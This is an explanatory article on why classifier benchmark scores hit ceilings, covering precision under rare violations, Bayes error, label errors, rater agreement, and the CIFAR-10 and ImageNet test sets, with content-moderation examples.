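# Performance ceilings on classifier benchmarks and what small gains are worth in content moderation

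## How classifiers are scored and why scores have a ceiling

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or social media posts into those that break the rules and those that do not. Developers score a classifier on a test set of labelled examples kept out of its training, and count how often its answers match the labels. The best classifiers score in the mid-90s out of 100 or higher on many standard test sets, so a better model can add only a few points and often adds less than one.

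Every test set has a ceiling, the highest score it allows, which is often below 100. Researchers call a test saturated when strong models score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found saturation in 29. For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. They used the highest score any model had reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, since the real one is rarely known. The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the method treats large tests, whose size it heavily discounts (10,000 items count as 100). When they removed the discount, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks changed grade on the five-grade saturation scale, mostly to a neighbouring grade, but the order from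 least to most saturated barely changed.

### One table of flags

Most classifiers give each item a score, and whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. In an invented example, a moderation classifier scores 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. The chosen threshold gives the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
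| Violating | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of posts on which the classifier's answer matches the label, here 90 violating posts plus 882 harmless ones out of 1,000, or 97.2%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate, here 90 out of 108, or 83%. Prevalence is the share of all posts that violate, here 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that drops sharply when either is low. Here it is 0.87.

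Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one row of the table, so they stay put when the mix of violating and harmless posts changes. Precision draws on both rows. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, set out the dependence explicitly. In terms of prevalence it reads:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

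With recall fixed at 90% and the false-positive rate at 2%, the same classifier looks very different as violations become rarer.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 4.3% | 0.08 |

As violations become rarer, the classifier's accuracy rises while its precision falls sharply. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when violations are rare.

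Williams checked the formula on artificial data. He measured a simple classifier on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict its precision at one positive for every ten negatives. The predicted curve was close to the one he then measured. The prediction holds only if each class contains the same kind of posts in both datasets. Any error in the measured rates also carries over into the prediction, and according to *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), that error is often large enough to matter when the test set is limited in size and one class is rare.

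F1 also leaves out true negatives. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how this affects R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. The benchmark labels 52.7% of its records "unsafe". A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall and a precision equal to the prevalence of unsafe records, so its F1 is 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models in the study scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. At a prevalence of 10%, the same strategy would score only 0.18, so an F1 of 0.6 can be poor on one test set and respectable on another.

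All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold, but two other measures cover every threshold. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it, called the ROC AUC or just AUC, equals the probability that a random violating item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

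A ranking of six posts shows how AUC and average precision differ. From highest score to lowest, the posts are violating, harmless, violating, harmless, harmless, harmless. The violating post ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a violating and a harmless post, so the AUC is 0.875. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each violating post's position, here 1/1 and 2/3, which gives 0.83. Replacing each harmless post with ten copies of itself leaves the AUC at 0.875, because the violating post ranks higher in 70 of 80 pairs. But the second violating post is now twelfth, where precision is 2/12, so average precision falls to 0.58.

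*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a rare heart condition, reports average precision as its main measure because, with 471 negatives for every positive, average precision is far more sensitive to false positives than AUC is. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1.0 at any prevalence, so rarity lowers the scores of imperfect classifiers without lowering the ceiling. A modest average precision on a rare class is therefore not evidence that scores on the test can't improve.

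### Bayes error: what the inputs cannot settle

The information in an item does not always determine its class. Suppose a tenth of a test set consists of short posts such as "see you at school tomorrow", of which four in five are harmless and one in five is a threat, depending on earlier messages that the classifier never receives. The best answer to all of them is "harmless", which is wrong for one in five. Even if every other item is clear-cut, no classifier can have an expected error rate below 2%.

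That figure is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach given the information in the inputs. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula, which subtracts the probability of each item's most likely class from 1 and averages the results over all items. A larger model or more training data does not change the Bayes error, but more information in the input can lower it. A moderation system that reads the whole conversation therefore has a different and probably higher ceiling than one that reads single posts.

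The formula needs the true class probabilities, which nobody has for real photographs or posts. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) calls the true optimal error rate practically impossible to obtain. It can be no higher than the best error rate anyone has achieved, and researchers have built estimators to narrow the range, testing many of them on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set.

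### Label errors: when the answer key is wrong

A label error is a label that is wrong by the task's own definition: a photograph of a cat with the label "dog", or a plain insult that a tired rater passed as harmless. Its effect on accuracy follows from a short calculation. Take a test with two classes. Let *a* be the classifier's true accuracy, and let each label be wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the content of the item and of whether the classifier gets it right. The classifier's answer can match the label in two ways:

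- The classifier is right and so is the label, with probability *a*(1 − *e*).
- The classifier is wrong and so is the label, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two classes, two wrong answers agree, and the classifier earns a point for a mistake.

The sum is the accuracy that the test records:

observed accuracy = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) derives the same relation in terms of error rates, showing that observed error equals true error times (1 − 2*e*), plus *e*. The paper uses it for a different purpose, to show when a classifier can learn from bad labels.

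With 3% of labels wrong, the formula becomes 0.03 + 0.94*a*. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98% scores 95.12%, one at 99% scores 96.06%, and a perfect one scores 97%, which is the ceiling. Going from 98% to 99% halves the true error rate, from 2% to 1%, but the observed error rate falls by only about a fifth, from 4.88% to 3.94%. Most of the errors counted against the better classifier come from wrong labels.

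The formula implies that if label errors are random, no classifier can score above 97% on such a test by more than luck would allow. If one does, either the errors have a pattern that the classifier has learned, or the test items, including their wrong labels, leaked into its training data.

Bayes error and label errors together limit the score a classifier can reach. Renggli and colleagues prove a lemma for randomly replaced labels that, for two classes, reduces to the formula above with the Bayes error in place of the true error. If the ambiguous posts in the earlier example cause a Bayes error of 2%, and 3% of the labels are also wrong, the lowest error rate the test can show is 4.88% and the ceiling is 95.12%. That score could come from an ideal classifier on this test or from a good but imperfect one on a test without ambiguous posts.

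With more than two classes, a wrong prediction seldom matches a wrong label, so a classifier gains less accuracy from shared mistakes. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that the ceiling for accuracy on noisy labels is still 1 minus the label-error rate, for any number of classes. They assume that the chance of a label error depends only on the item's true class, that the correct label is the most common one within each class, and that a perfect classifier is possible.

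#### The same calculation for AUC

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues supply the counterpart for rankings, and here the two classes need separate error rates. Let *p* be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and *q* the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. Draw one item at random from each labelled group. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) both labels are right, and the labelled positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability *pq* both are wrong, the pair is the wrong way round, and the probability is 1 minus the true AUC. In the remaining cases one label is wrong, both items belong to the same true class, and the comparison is a coin toss. Adding up the cases gives the formula that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, state as a corollary:

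observed AUC = (1 − *p* − *q*) × true AUC + (*p* + *q*)/2

When *p* is 5% and *q* is 1%, a perfect ranking has a measured AUC of 0.97, and true AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 are measured as 0.951 and 0.961. Differences shrink by the same factor as in the accuracy example because *p* + *q* equals the value of 2*e* used there.

As long as *p* and *q* sum to less than 1, observed AUC rises linearly with true AUC, so the better of two classifiers also has the better expected score, even if raters err far more often on one class than on the other. Accuracy lacks that guarantee when the two error rates differ, because mistakes on the badly labelled class then count for less. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error (the average of the false-positive rate and the share of violating items missed) gives the same guarantee as AUC, and they offer evidence that essentially no other measure does.

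The AUC ceiling can be much lower when violations are rare, because *p* and *q* depend on how common violations are as well as on how often raters make mistakes. Suppose raters mark 1% of harmless posts as violating and 5% of violating posts as harmless. On a test set where half the posts violate, *p* is about 1% and *q* about 5%, so the AUC ceiling is 0.97. On a set where 1% violate, about half the posts labelled as violating are actually harmless. By Menon and colleagues' conversion, *p* is then 51%, and the AUC ceiling drops to about 0.74, although the accuracy ceiling is 99%. A perfect classifier can therefore get a mediocre AUC even when the raters are careful and well trained.

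#### Errors that are not random

Raters make most of their mistakes on hard items, and classifiers often get the same items wrong. The discussion so far has assumed instead that label errors are independent of the content.

Spam filtering ran into the problem early, because filters became more accurate than the people who labelled the mail. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, put the best filters' error rate below 0.5% on carefully labelled messages, and cite error rates of 3% to 7% for human labellers. They show that if 6% of labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1.0% can have a measured rate from 5.0% to 7.0%. The measured rate is lowest when all of the filter's mistakes are on messages the labeller also got wrong, and highest when none are.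 If the errors are random, the measured rates are 6.44% and 6.88%, which puts the filters in the right order, but if the errors are correlated, the worse filter can score better.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) produced such a reversal in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, using CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with about 51 human labels for each image. They corrupted 40% of the labels in a way that depended on the image, then trained two classifiers on the result. The classifiers scored 65.8% and 69.9% against clean labels, but 46.5% and 45.9% against the corrupted ones, so anyone choosing by the noisy score would have picked the worse classifier. A respectable benchmark has an error rate far below 40%, so the experiment shows only that reversals can happen. Researchers have used the ImageNet photographs to test whether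 they also happen at error rates of a few percent.

Testers who do not trust the independence assumption can instead use bounds on the true error rate. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived an upper and a lower bound for the case where labeller and classifier err together. They also calculated how many noisily labelled items are needed to match one perfectly labelled item. Even when label errors are random, the accuracy formula above implies that with 3% of labels wrong and a true error rate of 1%, a tester needs roughly four times as many items as with perfect labels to measure that error rate equally well.

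The line between Bayes error and label error is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Ghosh and colleagues observe that any task with overlapping classes is mathematically equivalent to one with perfectly separate classes whose labels are randomly corrupted, with a probability that varies from item to item. In practice, telling the two apart requires a definition against which to check the labels. Labeling a cat "dog" is an error. But when five raters split three to two over whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, it is unclear that the two in the minority are mistaken, and such disagreement limits scores however carefully anyone cleans the labels.

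### The bounded scale, and how to report a gain

Even on a test with flawless labels and no ambiguous items, scores bunch up just below the 100% ceiling. A developer who starts at 90% and halves the errors with each new model will report 95%, then 97.5%, 98.75% and 99.4%. The gains shrink from 5 points to about 0.6, even though each model halves the errors.

A one-point gain in accuracy can make a large difference for a classifier that looks for rare violations. The earlier classifier had 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate at a prevalence of 0.1%. Halving its false-positive rate raises accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, but it also raises precision from 4.3% to 8.3% and cuts the number of harmless posts flagged for each violation it catches from 22 to 11.

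There are three common ways to express a gain. Percentage points are the difference between two scores. Relative error reduction is the share of the old model's errors that the new model removes. The gain in log-odds is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two models' odds, where odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer (49 at 98% accuracy and 99 at 99%).

| Change in accuracy | Points | Relative error reduction | Gain in log-odds |
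|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1.0 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 90% to 91% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.12 |
| 98% to 99% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 98% to 99%, seen through 3% label errors | 0.94 | 19% | 0.22 |

A percentage point is one item in a hundred anywhere on the scale. That makes points a good measure of volume, which may be all that someone who pays reviewers by the item needs, but a bad measure of how much a classifier has improved.

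Relative error reduction fixes this and is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how many errors were removed. Removing 10 errors out of 20 and removing 1,000 out of 2,000 both count as a 50% reduction. On a small test set, halving the errors may mean correcting only a handful of items, and the change may be within sampling error, the variation due to which items are in the test.

Near the top of the scale, comparing log-odds gives almost the same result as relative error reduction, because the number of right answers hardly changes and only the errors change much. At lower scores the two measures differ. Halving the errors raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, while the log-odds step from 98% to 99% would raise it from 50% to only about 67%. Log-odds are symmetric at both ends of the scale, which suits error rates that may be near zero, but they are undefined for a perfect score and harder to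 explain to people outside statistics.

The organisers of the spam-filter evaluations at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search and filtering systems, used both ideas. As Cormack and Kołcz describe, typical AUC values for spam filters were 0.999 or higher, so the organisers reported the area above the curve as a percentage. An AUC of 0.999 became 0.1%, which made it easy to see when the area halved. They also averaged the log-odds of the two kinds of error and converted the result back into a rate. The invented moderation classifier, with a 2% false-positive rate and 10% of violations missed, would get 4.5%. They averaged log-odds because, in practice, moving the threshold tends to multiply the odds of one kind of error by about the factor by which it divides the odds of the other. The average therefore changes little, and filters with different thresholds can be compared.

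None of this helps when the labels are bad, as the last row of the table shows. In principle, the solution is to measure each score's distance from the ceiling instead of from 100%. With 3% of labels wrong at random, the two classifiers at 95.12% and 96.06% fall short of the 97% ceiling by 1.88 and 0.94 points, so the second classifier's shortfall is again half the first's. But this correction is only as good as the estimate of the ceiling. Half a point of uncertainty about the ceiling is modest for any real test set, yet a tester who believes that 2.5% of the labels are wrong will calculate an error reduction of about 40%, and one who believes 3.5% will calculate 68%.

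## CIFAR-10: estimating the lowest possible error

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, compared four neural-network designs published between 2015 and 2021 and found that newer designs made fewer errors. The newest, the Vision Transformer, made the fewest. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2023), in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, put the record error rate at 0.5%, which a Vision Transformer reached in 2021.

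A model with 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 gets 50 of the 10,000 test images wrong, so halving its error rate corrects 25 photographs. Researchers now often use CIFAR-10 as a routine check. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists a score of 98.0% for CLIP, a general-purpose image model, in the largest version it covers. *Carve VFM* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 as one of twelve tasks for checking how much accuracy large image models lose when compressed. Whether anyone can remove the last 50 errors depends on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

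### Turning human votes into an estimate

The Bayes error is the chance that an item's most likely class is wrong, averaged over all items, so estimating it requires class probabilities. Ishida and colleagues get these from soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of naming just one.

Suppose a test has two classes and five items, whose chances of being positive are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The best possible classifier answers "positive" for the first four and "negative" for the last. Its chances of being wrong are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.14, so the Bayes error is 14%. The fourth item alone contributes more than half of that error.

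The calculation can be done without a classifier or the items themselves. Ishida and colleagues applied it to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by converting reviewers' scores into chances of acceptance. They estimated that the Bayes error of the accept-or-reject decision was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023. Jeong and colleagues used film ratings in a similar way to estimate a Bayes error of about 31% for predicting whether a person will like a film, given only the film. A platform that has deleted its removed posts but kept several reviewers' verdicts on each could make the same calculation.

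For photographs, class probabilities have to be estimated from people's judgments. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, has about fifty raters classify each test image and uses the share who choose a class as its probability. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) calculated that on average 95.44% of an image's raters choose its most popular class. But among images officially labelled "cat", the share of raters who chose "cat" ranged from 4% to 100%, and for a few the majority chose dog, frog or deer.

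If 95.44% of raters agree with the most popular class, the remaining 4.56% is the Bayes error that Jeong and colleagues report for the ten-class task. Like Ishida and colleagues, they also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, for which Ishida's group collected about 67 labels per test image. For some estimates, both groups merged the ten classes into two, such as animals and vehicles for CIFAR-10.

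| Test set | Classes | Estimated Bayes error | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.50% | 0.05% (Vision Transformer) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.56% | 0.5% (Vision Transformer) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 3.48% | 3.85% (ResNet-18, scored on raters' labels) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 28.25% | 3.09% (best published) |

In three of the four rows, the model's error rate is about a ninth or a tenth of the estimated minimum. So either the estimates are wrong for the labels used to score those models, or something improperly lowered the models' error rates.

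### Why the estimates came out too high

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the Vision Transformer's error rate was artificially low. About 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set, so a model can get some answers right from memory. They retested the model on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced, and on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble the original. Its error rate rose slightly on the first and much more on the second, but stayed below the estimated lowest possible error on both.

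The better explanation is that the two sets of labels measure different things. The CIFAR-10 team searched the web for each class name, shrank the photographs they found, and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. Each official label therefore comes from a search that returned a full-size photograph. The CIFAR-10H raters saw only the shrunken version and had to choose among ten classes. Their votes show how unsure people are about a tiny picture, and a model trained on 50,000 tiny pictures can be much more certain.

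To test this, Ishida and colleagues drew a label at random from each image's votes and scored the Vision Transformer against those labels instead. Its error rate was level with the estimate or slightly above it. No classifier can be expected to beat the estimate on labels drawn this way, because when raters split 80 to 20 on an image, even the best answer is wrong 20% of the time. That the two figures were so close suggests the model had almost reached the limit for the raters' labels. The limit for the official labels is lower, but the votes don't show what it is.

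Rater mistakes also push the estimate up, because a careless click looks the same as real doubt. If every image in a two-class test were perfectly clear and raters pressed the wrong button once in 200 times, the estimated Bayes error would be 0.5%, which equals the entire two-class estimate for CIFAR-10. Jeong and colleagues suspect that mistakes by non-expert raters distorted their figures, and they concede that no method can recover the Bayes error from very noisy labels.

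Having few raters pushes the estimate down instead. An image that is truly a coin toss between two classes should add 0.5 to the average. With one rater it adds 0, because there is no disagreement to record. With three raters, the vote is unanimous a quarter of the time and splits two to one otherwise, so the image adds 0.25 on average. With fifty it adds about 0.44. The shortfall is much smaller for clear images. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that it falls in inverse proportion to the number of raters when the classes are well separated, but only to the square root of that number for images near an even split. For two-class CIFAR-10 with fifty raters, the shortfall is at most 0.276 percentage points. The earlier guarantee allowed 55.7 points, which is useless because the lowest possible error cannot exceed 50%. The new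 limit is still more than half of the 0.50% estimate, but having few raters cannot explain why the estimates are too high.

### Repairing imperfect soft labels

Jeong and colleagues designed their 2023 estimator for soft labels with random noise. Suppose an image has a true 0.6 chance of being positive, and two raters put the chance at 0.8 and 0.4. Treating each rating separately gives chances of error of 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. The right answer is 0.4, and the estimate is too low because the second rating is scored as if the other class were likelier. The denoising estimator first averages the ratings, which gives 0.6 and makes "positive" the likelier class. It then averages the chance that "positive" is wrong according to each rater, 0.2 and 0.6, to get 0.4. Ishida and colleagues had already proposed a similar correction, but theirs required knowing the likelier class for each item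 in advance.

When an item has only one ordinary label, Jeong and colleagues average the labels of similar items instead. To limit the effect of extreme values, they also split the data into groups and take the median of the groups' estimates, which lowers the ten-class CIFAR-10 figure from 4.56% to 4.40%. Neither step brings the estimate down to 0.5%. With fifty yes-or-no votes per image, denoising amounts to counting the votes against the most popular class. Averaging cancels only errors that are equally likely to go in either direction, so it doesn't correct for raters who are consistently too unsure because the pictures are small.

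The 2025 work on soft labels and calibration addresses that kind of distortion. It assumes that the votes rank the images correctly from least to most likely to be positive, even if the percentages are wrong. The method, called isotonic calibration, sorts the images by their share of positive votes and fits a non-decreasing curve to their official labels. Suppose 80% of raters chose "animal" for each of 1,000 photographs, and 998 of these have the official label "animal". The curve replaces 0.8 with 0.998, so each photograph adds 0.002 to the estimate instead of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected votes severely overestimated the lowest possible error, and calibration reduced the estimate to a far more plausible level.

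The assumption about order matters because good calibration alone is not enough. If half the images are animals and a rater gives every image a 50% chance of being an animal, the ratings are perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error would be 50% even if the classes were easy to tell apart. In simulations with no other noise, the estimates stayed almost indistinguishable from the truth when fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. The theory covers only two classes, and any mistakes in the official labels carry over into the calibrated estimate.

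Since the true Bayes error is unknown, researchers check such methods with FeeBee, a test by Renggli and colleagues. It replaces a known share of the labels with coin flips and checks whether the estimate rises as it should. If the best model has an error rate of 0.05% and coin flips replace 20% of the labels, the Bayes error of the noisy data must lie between 10% and 10.04%. On two-class CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration missed the permitted range by an average of about 0.3 percentage points across many noise levels. Beta calibration, which assumes a curve of a particular shape, missed by 2.4 points, and the best of the ten variants missed by 0.25.

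Those misses are small, but they are several times the Vision Transformer's two-class error rate of 0.05%. The mathematical guarantee is looser still. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of images, so for 10,000 images it is about 4.6 percentage points multiplied by an unspecified constant. The methods can show that the raw votes mislead, but not whether the last five errors in 10,000 are avoidable.

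Moderation systems are more often evaluated by AUC than by accuracy, and the same approach can estimate the best possible AUC. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derive this limit by comparing pairs of items. An ideal ranking puts the item more likely to be positive first, and it is wrong only when that item turns out negative and the other positive. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial points, 20% of them positive, the calibrated estimates came close to the true value. Estimates from uncalibrated soft labels were off by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

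Unlike the Bayes error, the best possible AUC can't be estimated without an estimate of prevalence, and it is harder to estimate when a class is rare. Even with exact soft labels, the guaranteed margin of error at 1% prevalence is about five times as wide as for a balanced set of the same size. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the approach to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

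### Does agreement between raters cap a classifier's score?

Collecting fifty labels per item is expensive, and most projects have only two or three. Many researchers therefore measure how often two raters agree and treat the result as the highest score a classifier can get.

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, argue that this is a practical limit. They hired 83 native speakers to label most of 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. Raters labelled about 15% of the tweets twice, so the researchers could compare agreement between raters with the scores of classifiers trained on the labels. They measured both with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

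On Polish tweets, the classifier's alpha levelled off at 0.536 after 150,000 labelled tweets, just below the raters' 0.571. On Slovenian tweets, it levelled off at 0.459, compared with the raters' 0.485. On English tweets, it had reached only 0.516, compared with the raters' 0.613, but was still improving as the training set grew. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that paying for more labels is no longer worthwhile once a classifier gets close to the raters' agreement, unless the topic changes.

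Mozetič and colleagues' own data include exceptions to the limit set by agreement between raters. On tweets about Dow Jones companies, the classifier slightly exceeded the raters' alpha of 0.438. It also exceeded the raters on Polish and Slovenian tweets, as measured by a version of F1. On German tweets, two people with very different standards of consistency had done over 90% of the labelling. The raters' alpha there was only 0.344, and the classifier beat it from the start. The researchers advise against using agreement as a guide when alpha is below 0.4. They call it an approximate limit, which fits these exceptions better than a strict limit would.

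Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argue that agreement between annotators does not limit a model's performance, even in principle. In their first simulation, two raters labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these labels, then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58.

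Suppose two raters each give the right answer 90% of the time on a two-class task and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so their agreement is 82%. A perfect classifier agrees with either rater 90% of the time, because only the rater makes mistakes. If the test uses the majority vote of three such raters as its label, the perfect classifier scores 97.2%. The same raters therefore have an agreement of 82% but produce a ceiling of 90% or 97.2%, depending on whether each label comes from one rater or a majority of three.

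A classifier that learns from many noisy labels can approach this perfect classifier, because it learns what raters usually say and gives that answer every time. Differences in strictness between raters also help. If one rater calls borderline posts positive and another calls them negative, the model learns a compromise that is closer to each rater than they are to each other. In their second round of simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how strict and how consistent the raters were, whether the model answered at random in proportion to its probabilities, and whether the raters used a second piece of information that the model lacked. By a count of their results, the model scored higher than the raters' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 settings.

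Among the 27 settings in which the model always gave its most likely answer, it lost in only one. In that setting, the raters were highly consistent and applied the same standard, and the model lacked a factor that influenced the raters half as much as the one it could use. The researchers chose the settings to include both outcomes, so winning 46 out of 54 is weak evidence of how often models win in practice. However, Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 real systems, described in six papers, that outperformed the agreement between raters.

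The simulations also explain why the limit looks real. Noisy ratings lower both the raters' agreement and the model's score, so the two are correlated (0.48 in the first simulation). Most older models also missed much of what raters noticed, so they scored below the raters. Mozetič and colleagues used support vector machines and a simple probabilistic classifier, which predate today's language models. Their plateaus may reflect these models' limited ability to extract information from tweets as much as disagreement among the raters.

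Rater agreement is therefore a sensible point at which to stop improving a classifier when raters are consistent and share a standard, and when the classifier lacks context or knowledge that they use. A capable model can exceed that level when raters disagree because of independent mistakes or different degrees of strictness, and the model has enough labels to average these out. Where raters disagree about what counts as a violation, a model that averages their labels may score well without being right.

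It is not suspicious for a classifier's accuracy to exceed the rate at which two raters agree. An error rate below the Bayes error estimated from many raters' votes is a warning sign only if the test labels are single votes drawn from the same process. If the labels are majority votes or were based on full-size photographs, the highest possible score can be much higher.

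## ImageNet: wrong labels in the test set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photographs introduced in 2009. In research papers the name usually means ImageNet-1k, the part that the organisers of an annual competition released in 2012. It has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, objects and places, with over a million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers never published the test labels, so researchers use the validation set as their test set. They usually report top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first choice.

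AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that began the modern surge in image recognition, scores 56% on ImageNet. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) listed a top score of 91.0%. Four years later, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) measured almost the same score, 90.7%, for EVA-02, the best model on the leaderboard of timm, a widely used library of image models. About nine photographs in a hundred still count as errors, and in many of those cases the model is right and the label is wrong.

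### One label per photograph

The makers of ImageNet took their classes from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and searched the web for photographs of each. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the photographs. They saw a photograph with the class it was supposed to show and confirmed or denied that the object was there, without being offered any other class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that untrained people cannot realistically choose from 1,000 classes, so a yes-or-no question was the practical option.

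The question works well for a photograph of one distinctive object but fails when there are several. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a desk, a monitor and a printer. The worker was right to confirm the mouse, but a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong. Workers also accepted labels they might have rejected if they had seen a better one. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a school bus labeled "passenger car" and a feather boa labeled "quill".

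Some ImageNet classes are the same thing under two names. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, and the photographs do not show which search term found them. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are also separate classes. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the class contains photographs of sunglasses. In other classes, most or all of the photographs do not match the name. Every validation photograph labeled "canoe" shows a kayak. An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 validation photographs in the "black-footed ferret" class shows that species, and 80% show domestic ferrets.

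Duplicate photographs also cause errors. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set, each under a different label, so a model that remembers the training photograph will give the wrong answer. After Kisel and colleagues removed these and the duplicates within the validation set, EfficientNetV2, a model trained on ImageNet, scored one point higher.

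### The 2020 relabelling

Beyer and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, relabelled the validation set to find out whether recent gains were real. They had five computer-vision experts label 256 photographs, then chose, from 19 image models, the six whose combined guesses included 97% of the labels the experts had accepted. The candidate labels for each photograph were the six models' guesses and the original label.

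If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without a check, which settled about half of the photographs. For each of the remaining 24,889, five raters judged whether each candidate label was present. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and the researchers dropped the other 3,163 because no label survived. Their new measure, ReaL accuracy (for "reassessed labels"), counts a model's first choice as correct if it matches any of the accepted labels.

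| | Accuracy on original labels | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original ImageNet labels | 100% | 90.02% |

The two strongest models, NoisyStudent and BiT-L, agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. NoisyStudent led BiT-L by 0.83 points, or about 415 photographs, on the original labels, but by only 0.01 points, or about five photographs, on the new ones.

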